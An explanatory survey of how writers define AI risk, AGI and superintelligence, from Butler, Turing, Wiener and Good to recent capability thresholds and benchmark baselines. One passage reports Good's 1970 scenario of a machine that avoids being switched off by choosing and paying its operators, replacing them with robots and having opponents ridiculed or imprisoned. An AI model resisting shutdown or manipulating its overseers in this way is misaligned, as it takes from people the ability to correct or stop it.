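# Definitions of AI risk: what people fear when AI surpasses human capability

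## The parts of a definition of AI risk

AI risk is the possibility of harm from artificial intelligence (AI). People use the phrase for harms as different as online fraud, lost jobs and human extinction. In a narrower use, which began with a few mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s, it means the harm people expect from machines becoming more capable than humans. Writers who use it this way still disagree about what they fear. Some fear a machine that is cleverer than every living person, while others fear one that simply works too fast for anyone to stop. The outcomes they fear range from extinction to a slow loss of human influence.

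### Risk, hazard, severity and likelihood

In safety work, a hazard is anything that could cause harm, and a risk combines the chance of that harm with its severity. A drum of solvent in a warehouse is a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on who handles it, whether there is a flame nearby and how many people work in the building. With AI, the hazard is often a system with a certain ability. A program that can find flaws in other software poses a different risk on the open internet than on a computer with no network connection, even though its ability is the same.

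Severity is how much harm an event would do, and likelihood is the probability that it happens, usually within a stated period. People usually combine the two by multiplying them. Suppose, for illustration, that an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive. The expected loss is 8 million lives, which is more than a certain loss of 5 million. So a person can think a catastrophe very unlikely and still give it the highest priority. Others distrust this calculation because the result depends on the 1 in 1,000 estimate, and there are no past cases to check it against. People can still examine the assumptions behind the estimate about what the machine would be able to do and how that would lead to the deaths.

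### The broad use and the narrow use

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, is a good specimen of the broad use. In its second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) deal with general-purpose AI, that is, systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, and they sort the risks into three groups:

- Malicious use is harm that somebody intends: scams and blackmail, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons.
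- Malfunctions are failures of the system itself. Ordinary unreliability belongs here, and so does loss of control, roughly the case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control.
- Systemic risks arise from the spread of AI through society, and the two that the writers take up are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

None of these groups depends on how a system compares with people. Bengio and colleagues cover only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leave out the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental questions that the 2025 edition also treated. But that frontier is set by comparing AI systems with each other, not with people. Someone can commit fraud with an AI assistant that isn't superhuman. In the experiments on influence that they report, AI-generated content can be as effective as what people write, which is enough to do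 harm if the content costs little to produce and there is a lot of it. Of the eight kinds of risk they cover, loss of control comes closest to the narrow use, and it shares a heading with reliability problems.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is an example of the narrow use. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote it for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe that results from an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and capability rises faster and faster. That description excludes scams, however much damage they do.

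People who mix the two uses misunderstand each other. Bengio and colleagues say that some of the risks on their list are already causing documented harm, while others are more uncertain but could be severe. Someone who says AI risk is already here and someone who calls it speculation may both be right about different risks.

### Capability, propensity and the names for advanced AI

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, whether or not its operators allow it. Propensity is what it tends to do with its capabilities. For example, a chatbot may be able to write a persuasive lie but hardly ever write one, so an examiner who tests whether it can lie learns little about how often it does. Misalignment concerns propensity, because a misaligned system has goals or tendencies that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend.

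Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on which people and which tasks. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding defines AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task at least as well as any human. Read literally, an AI that only just met this definition would already surpass every individual person, since nobody is at once the best chess player, the best translator and the best chemist. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across virtually all cognitive tasks, though writers disagree on whether it must outperform the best individuals or large organisations.

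### Warnings before 1970

The fear is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, writing as "Cellarius", published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that people were building their own successors and would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them, but he still called for every machine to be destroyed. Butler wrote about machines with power and self-regulation, and Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, later wrote about machines that think. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) thought that such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them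 to take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments that Luke Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog, 2012). In another warning from 1951, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but added that the species would still feel "greatly humbled". Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then argued that a machine doesn't have to be cleverer than people to be dangerous. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described draughts programs that clearly outplayed their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, but his main concern was speed. If a machine acts faster than its operators can understand it, they may not know until too late that they should switch it off,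 so they should make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. By then the statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war, was writing about machines that design other machines.

### Four questions

These writers agree that machines may get the better of people and on little else. To compare them, or to compare any two definitions of AI risk in the narrow sense, it helps to put the same four questions to each:

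1. Which capability must the machine have?
2. Compared with whom?
3. By what steps does the capability lead to harm?
4. What is the outcome?

Wiener's answers to the first two questions are unusually modest. His machine needs speed and some ability to learn, and it only has to be faster than the person in charge of it. The machine is given the wrong purpose and acts before anyone has time to correct it. The outcome depends on where the machine is used. In a bottle factory whose program maximises output, unsold bottles bankrupt the owner. In a war, a machine that learned from games with badly chosen rules for victory could win on points at the cost of national survival. The same mechanism can lead to a business failure or a catastrophe, which is a reason to keep the third question, about the steps, separate from the fourth, about the outcome.

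### Good's ultraintelligent machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the passage that later writers quote most. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints the whole passage, along with Good's note that he finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964.

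Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people by a wide margin in all intellectual activities, though he gives no way to measure the margin. His argument depends on only one of these activities, the design of machines. A system that surpassed people at designing AI but was poor at law or poetry would not meet his definition, yet it could still set off the process he describes.

Good compares the machine with the cleverest individual. That standard may be too low for designing computers, because people rarely design them alone. A machine could outdo any single engineer and still do worse than a firm with several thousand of them, so it would not necessarily improve on the existing design. Good doesn't address this, and his "unquestionably" is too strong as it stands. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician, was more careful in his 1949 lectures, which lukeprog quotes.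 He thought that machines could build machines more complex than themselves only above a certain critical size, and that machines below it would build simpler ones.

The steps in Good's passage all lead from capability to more capability. Instead of a step from there to harm, the passage has a condition that the machine be docile. Editors and admirers have tended to drop this condition, as MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* does by ending the quotation with a full stop after "need ever make". Barrat restores the clause in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* and infers that Good did not expect people to know how to control the machine; they would have to learn it from the machine itself.

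That reading seems right, and it makes the condition odd. Docility is a propensity, but the ultraintelligent machine is defined only by its capability, so the definition gives no reason to expect docility. Good also does not say how much docility is enough. People would be asking the machine how to control it before they had the means to do so. They could probably trust the answer if the machine was already docile, but otherwise it might be useless or worse, and people so much less intelligent than the machine would have trouble telling whether to trust it. Wiener had seen the same difficulty in slavery, where the owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

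The only outcome Good describes here is favorable. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which Barrat connects with the nuclear arms race and the other troubles from which Good hoped better thinking would save people. Good does not describe here what happens if the machine is not docile, but in a 1959 paper that lukeprog quotes, he had written that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

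By 1970 he had some of the missing steps as well. To those who proposed to keep a hand on the power switch he replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, see to it that they were well paid, choose older men with no fear for their jobs and later put robots in their place. It could have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. His conclusion was that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, as they do with politicians. This is a fuller definition of AI risk than the famous one, with a route from capability to harm that a critic can attack at each point. (Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years, told Barrat that he afterwards changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, so the text of 1965 was not his last word.)

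### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement with a long list of signatories. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of the four parts of a definition, the statement includes only the harm, which is extinction. It does not specify what the AI would be able to do, whether it would surpass anyone, or how people would die.

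The sentence doesn't give a likelihood either. Someone can rank a danger with pandemics as a priority while thinking it far less probable than a pandemic, if they also think it would be worse. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) goes further, describing a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The release also refers to "advanced, future AI systems", which at least suggests a capability that today's systems lack. Both phrases are the organisation's own, and signing the sentence did not mean endorsing them.

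The statement was deliberately short. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people were discussing a broad spectrum of risks from AI but found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones, and a succinct statement was meant to make this easier. It succeeded in attracting signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists; the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Leaders of Meta did not sign. A longer text that specified a mechanism would very likely have lost some of these signatories.

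The drawback is that the sentence fits quite different fears. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, wrote to a news outlet of "numerous pathways" to large-scale harm, including the use of AI to create bioweapons. That route requires a person who wants to kill and a system with extensive biological knowledge, but not Good's machine or any other that surpasses people in general capability. A safeguard against it, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would do little about an intelligence explosion. Someone can therefore endorse the whole statement while rejecting the narrow use of "AI risk".

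## What it means to surpass human capability

The 2023 statement could leave out the capability because it only set a priority. Anyone who wants to say when machines surpass people has to decide which tasks count, which people to compare the machines with, and how much better the machines must be. By some of these standards, machines surpassed people long ago. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that Google's search engine has recalled more than any single person can for at least a decade, and nobody describes it as AGI.

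### Which tasks

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is ambiguous because it could be measured by occupations, hours or wages. A system that did all of a country's office work but none of its nursing, cooking or building might meet the definition by wages but not by hours. The definition excludes unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children. It also requires autonomy, so a system that outperforms accountants only while an accountant directs it would not qualify.

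Google DeepMind defines AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft describes a common view of AGI as the point at which AI can match people at all tasks (both quoted in Fletcher and Khan). DeepMind's definition leaves out physical work. The one Suleyman describes includes it, so taken literally, a system that could do everything except fold a shirt would not qualify. Both definitions require AI only to match humans, while OpenAI's requires it to outperform them.

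In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and the other is generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The grid classifies systems by their results, whatever process produces them. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, physical skills add to a system's generality but aren't required for it, and the tasks should be ones that people value outside the laboratory. The grid separates the Go program AlphaGo, which plays better than almost anyone and does nothing else, from a system that does many things tolerably. But it has only two levels of generality, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five instead.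 This seems more useful for assessing risk, since a system may be general enough to carry out a cyberattack from start to finish but not to run a school.

Neither scheme includes a list of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes one from psychology. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult", and follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in dividing cognition into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception. The paper adapts psychological tests for people in ten equally weighted domains and turns the results into a score from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent is AGI. A system that has full marks in nine domains but no long-term memory scores 90 per cent. It isn't AGI, and greater ability in mathematics can't make up the difference.

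This is the most concrete of the task lists, though it has gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definition, rates the list highly for naming its reference group precisely, but finds that it leaves open whether performing when prompted is enough. This matters because an educated adult often notices unprompted that something needs doing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the work of Morris and colleagues, criticises existing efforts for not covering the full breadth of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. The list's scale also stops at 100 per cent, so it can show that a system has matched an educated adult but not how far it has surpassed one.

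### Every task a computer could pose

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter went to the other extreme and counted every task that a computer program could set. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give it a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
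- μ (mu) is an environment, that is, a task together with the world in which it takes place. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
- *V*, with π above it and μ below, is the total reward that this agent can expect to collect in this environment.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it.
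- 2 to the power of minus *K*(μ) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ (sigma) means that one adds up the weighted rewards over all the environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the sum, the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of 1/1,048,576. Equal success therefore counts 1,024 times as much in the first environment as in the second.

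Nobody can calculate this number exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and even a single weight can't be computed in general. To show that a 20-bit program is the shortest one for its environment, a tester would have to run every shorter program and check whether any of them produces the same environment. Some of those programs never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. The tester can therefore find short programs but can't be sure in general that no shorter one exists. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that an approximation can approach the true value with more and more computing, but nobody can tell how close it is.

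The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection matters because different weights can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter's weights are also awkward for assessing AI risk. A biology laboratory or a parliament would take a very long program to simulate, so an agent's success there would add almost nothing to its score.

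The formula does offer a scale that isn't defined by comparison with people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses this scale loosely. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The report treats intelligence as a continuum that runs through human level and far past it, up to AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score and is incomputable. It doesn't claim to have measured anything on the continuum, and to say where a machine surpasses people, it still has to compare the machine with people.

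### Which humans, and by how much

Morris and colleagues express performance in percentiles. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's description of the levels, a general system is "Competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" when it exceeds all humans. Comparing a system with skilled adults sets a much higher standard than comparing it with all adults. The median adult can't translate Portuguese into Finnish at all, so a system needs very little ability to do better, while the median professional translator is hard to beat.

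Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "Competent" level, which is based on the median skilled adult, although the two standards differ on any task that takes training. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, because they think existing models already are. "Human-level" would then describe the system's performance only on the last tasks on which it caught up with humans, and its typical performance could be much higher.

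Other writers compare AI with the most capable people. One sample definition in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AGI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which most writers would call superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists "top-human-expert-dominating AI", forecasters' term for a system that matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and researchers checked it.

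The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to popularize the word "superintelligence", defines it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as any intellect that "greatly exceeds" what people can do mentally in "virtually all domains of interest". In a 1998 essay, he had used the best human brains as the standard and included wisdom and social skills among the abilities to be surpassed. He did not count a company or the scientific community as a superintelligence. Such groups can do things that no individual can, but they lack some abilities that individuals have. The scientific community, for example, cannot hold a conversation in real time.

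Neither Good's "far surpass" nor Bostrom's "greatly" specifies a margin. Chess ratings show why the size of the margin matters. A player rated 50 points above an opponent can expect to score about 57 points in 100 games, and one rated 400 points above can expect to score about 91. The first player's opponent still wins often. A machine that had only just surpassed people in some contest would be like the first player, and people could reasonably hope to beat it sometimes.

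In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably. Fletcher and Khan note the change from 2023, when the institute asked only for a pause. The introduction describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories therefore endorsed a statement that specifies a capability, unlike those of the extinction statement. But "all humans" can mean each person separately or everyone working together, and a ban would take effect much sooner under the first reading. Under either reading, a developer can confirm that a system fits the description only after building it, so an enforceable ban would need a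 substitute measure that inspectors can check beforehand, such as the amount of computing used in training.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, uses "superintelligence" to describe a product. In his letter *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), he promised everyone an assistant that would help them reach their own goals, create things and be better friends. He told investors at the time that Meta meant AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. That definition is at least as broad as the institute's, but he didn't say which humans the AI would surpass or by how much, and the uses in his letter require much less capability. People who sign a petition against superintelligence probably have a different machine in mind from people who look forward to using it in a pair of glasses. Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" adds that the technology should be "in service of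 people", which is a hope about the AI's propensities and doesn't change how capable it would be.

### Organisations instead of individuals

Groups of people run most of the things that people fear losing control of, such as armies, power grids and research programmes, so Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with organisations. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, don't qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies running at once. They concede that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, but they place it between AGI and ASI.

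Under one definition, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. It should also do so in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". With 20,000 experts, the machine would have to better 200,000 person-years of work within a year. The standard is whatever the most suitable person or team from the whole human population could achieve, so outperforming a poorly run group isn't enough.

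The definition specifies the year 2010 because people's abilities depend on their tools. An engineer can do things with a computer that the same engineer can't do with a slide rule, so the standard for surpassing humans rises as technology improves. In the extreme case, people could do anything a superintelligence can by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years from 2010 would not be enough time to do this. The history of AI supports their judgment, since the field took that decade to reach GPT-3.

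Fixing the date keeps the standard constant, but in a real contest the machine would face people with the newest tools, including other AI systems. It could outperform the experts of 2010 and still lose. The comparison is also impractical to run, because it would mean isolating 20,000 experts for ten years with old laptops. Some tasks can't be done fast enough to meet the definition's demand for speed. As the report stresses, an ASI would not be all-powerful, and experiments on living organisms can go only as fast as the biological processes they study. If a trial has to follow patients for ten years and no simulation can replace it, an ASI could not finish it in one year. "Virtually all tasks" allows for such exceptions, but they may include much of medicine.

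Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition called "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI when it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people. This could be a much higher bar, because people who use AI might outperform AI alone for a long time. Genewein and colleagues rejected the definition partly because readers may overlook that, even if people could add no cognitive work, they would still be needed to get what people find worthwhile from the machine.

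That is true, but it only concerns the name, which could be changed. The rejected definition has advantages for studying AI risk. It still works as the human baseline changes, because the people in the comparison always have the latest AI. Researchers can already run the comparison task by task, by giving a problem to a system with and without human partners. The definition also matters for control, because as long as people improve the result, anyone who wants the best result has a reason to keep them involved.

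### An example with two skills

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents an economic model of firms that employ people and AI. It separates competence, which is skill at productive tasks, from coordination, which is how well agents work together, and shows that a machine needs both to surpass organisations.

Suppose a job requires coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores 1 and 9. The model combines the two scores by their harmonic mean, which penalises a weak skill, so the coder and the writer each have a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8 when working alone. As a pair, they average 5 on each skill and have a competence of 5. An AI that scores 3 on both skills has a competence of 3, which is higher than either person's but lower than the pair's. Any test that examined one candidate at a time would therefore rank the AI first.

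If the AI scores 10 in both coding and writing, humans can no longer match it by teaming up, because a team's average score in a skill can't exceed its best member's score. This AI is "supercompetent", which Imas and colleagues define as "more competent than every human" in every productive domain. An AI is "superintelligent" if it "dominates the convex hull of human capabilities". The convex hull is the set of average profiles that mixes of people could have, and each profile includes coordination as well as the productive skills. A supercompetent AI already beats every mix at coding and writing, so the two terms differ only in coordination.

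In the example coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, specialist coordinators have 0.97, and the average is about 0.78. The output per member of a firm with *m* members is

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{1.75\,m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{c-1}$$

where *L* is the firm's competence and *c* its average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which soon levels off. The last factor is the net effect of working with colleagues, which lowers output per member as the firm grows if *c* is below 1 and raises it if *c* is above 1.

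With scores of 10 and 10 and average human coordination, the AI does best in firms of about seven copies, where the formula gives 29 units of output per copy. A human firm of seven (three coders, three writers and a coordinator) makes 13 per person. In a firm of 1,000 copies, the AI's output falls below 13 per copy. With a coordination score of 1.04, output per copy instead rises with firm size, from about 50 in a firm of seven to 76 in a firm of 1,000 and 100 in a firm of a million. The supercompetent AI easily beats human teams of the same size, and a buyer can have as many AI teams as they can pay for, but only the AI with the higher coordination score gains from forming a giant organisation.

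The paper gives two slightly different thresholds for superintelligence. In the general model, the AI has to beat every human mix, so a coordination score of 0.98 would be enough. In the worked example, the score must also pass 1, where returns to size start to increase. The formula is also a convenience, which Imas and colleagues call "a little 'ad hoc'", and they say that their scenarios aren't forecasts, so the numbers aren't evidence about real firms. Still, the model gives reason to doubt that a machine better than each of us at everything is automatically better than all of us together. Imas and colleagues consider current AI systems fairly poor at coordinating, even where they match or exceed people at individual tasks.

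### Definitions by effect

Some writers define advanced AI by its effect on the world instead of comparing it with people. "Transformative AI", a term Holden Karnofsky introduced in 2016, is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a test based partly on ability and partly on effect. An AI agent passes for a given job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI, and AI is transformative once it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the declaration of AGI to 100 billion dollars of profit, which a company might earn from a popular product of modest ability.

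An AI's capability does not determine how much it changes society. A superintelligence that never left its developer's laboratory would not yet have transformed anything. Conversely, AI no more capable than today's might change the economy just by becoming much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold every year, work that costs a billion dollars today will cost just under 1,000 dollars in ten years. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when widespread products use it, and when it measurably affects society. Electric power raised productivity only two to four decades after American factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster, but a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

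Definitions based on effects suit economists, who want to know when growth will change, but they are less useful for defining a danger because they apply only after the effect has occurred. Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety measures be based on capabilities, since a dangerous capability can matter before anyone deploys it widely. They add that such capabilities may appear before AGI under any definition. A system can be superhuman at finding software flaws without meeting most of the thresholds below.

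### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Which tasks | Which humans | By what margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Google DeepMind's wording | Most cognitive tasks | Unspecified | A tie is enough |
| AGI, common view according to Suleyman | All tasks | Unspecified | A tie is enough |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work, done autonomously | Unspecified | Any |
| "Competent" AGI, Morris and colleagues | Most tasks | Skilled adults | 50th percentile |
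| "Superhuman" level, Morris and colleagues | Most tasks | Every individual | Any |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | A well-educated adult | A tie in every domain |
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks | The median person | Roughly a tie |
| AGI, Vinding | Any cognitive task | Any individual | A tie is enough |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best professionals | A tie is enough |
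| Ultraintelligent machine, Good | All intellectual activities | The cleverest individual | "Far" |
| Superintelligence, Bostrom | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans (in 1998, the best brains) | "Greatly" |
| Superintelligence, 2025 statement | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans, singly or together | "Significantly" |
| Superintelligence, Zuckerberg | "Every way" | Unspecified | Any |
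| Supercompetent AI, Imas and colleagues | Every productive domain | Every individual | Any |
| Superintelligent AI, Imas and colleagues | Every productive domain, and coordination | Every possible mix of people | Any |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Better, in about a tenth of the time |
| "Human obsolescence" (rejected) | General intelligence overall | A large group working with the system | People add virtually nothing |
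| Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter | All computable tasks, simpler ones weighted more | None | A continuous score |
| Transformative AI, Karnofsky | Unspecified | None | Change on the scale of the industrial revolution |
| Transformative AI, Mann | Half of all jobs, weighted by money | Applicants for the job | Good enough to be hired |

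## How to tell whether a system has surpassed humans

Most of the definitions in the table compare a machine with people, so applying one requires scores for both. A developer can run a new model through a test in a few days. Testing people takes longer and costs more, and the participants are seldom the people the definition names.

### Who the humans are

Researchers compare a system's test score with a human score, called the human baseline, which can be unreliable. By 2023 the best systems scored above the human baseline on six of the ten English comprehension tests in SuperGLUE, a set released in 2019, and some people concluded that machines understood language better than humans do. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), on natural language understanding, examines where the human scores came from. On almost every test,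 the systems answered all the questions but people answered only a sample, in one case 3 per cent. The people who took one of the reading tests earned 3.60 dollars an hour. Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the answer key marks it as true that washing your hair with shower gel is bad. An error like this costs a careful reader a point and may reward a system that has learned the quirks of thousands of similar answers.

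In most of the ten tests, the human score was the majority vote of several people, but in the test on word meanings it was an average of individual scores. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94 per cent of the time. On word meanings, humans scored 80 per cent and the best of the leading systems scored 77.7, so a vote would probably have widened the human lead.

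The choice of human baseline matters even more in ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes tests for AI. At least two people solved each puzzle, so people as a group score 100 per cent, while the average test-taker scored 60 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 90.4 per cent, far above the average person but below the group. The group's score also depends on how many people try each puzzle, so a puzzle that most people fail can still count as one that humans can solve. For example, if ten people each have a 30 per cent chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two succeed is about 85 per cent.

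Other tests compare a system with the best people available. The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo bring together twelve of the world's top competitive programmers. In 2025 one of them, Przemysław Dębiak, narrowly beat OpenAI's system in the division for open-ended problems. In 2026 OpenAI's system won that division easily. *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that it then solved all five problems in the other division, including two that none of the twelve could solve. This is good evidence that a machine has surpassed every individual at one kind of programming under a time limit. The limit matters because people might have caught up with more time. Dębiak guessed that they would have needed at least a few more days to match the machine's score on the open-ended problem.

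*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what readers need to judge a human baseline. It says developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use, along with any differences between their test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgement. Declerck and colleagues found that the makers of language tests often left out such details.

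### Tools, time and practice

ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newest test, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and how to win, and the score depends partly on how many actions they need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored at best 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game.

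With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, then misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported in July that two settings, which do much the same as the adapter, tripled Sol's score (OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)).

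ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models with each other, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since no human player has to rebuild a train of thought from written notes before every move. But the people in ARC Prize's tests had no scratch pad and no way to run code. In a third set-up, Astra could run code, and it wrote a route-finder for a maze game and a program to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

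Time limits also make comparisons with humans hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 scientific programming tasks. The AI systems started from working programs and had up to 12 hours to improve them. The result shows that the model can improve on what experts have produced, but not what the experts could have done with another 12 hours and a score to beat.

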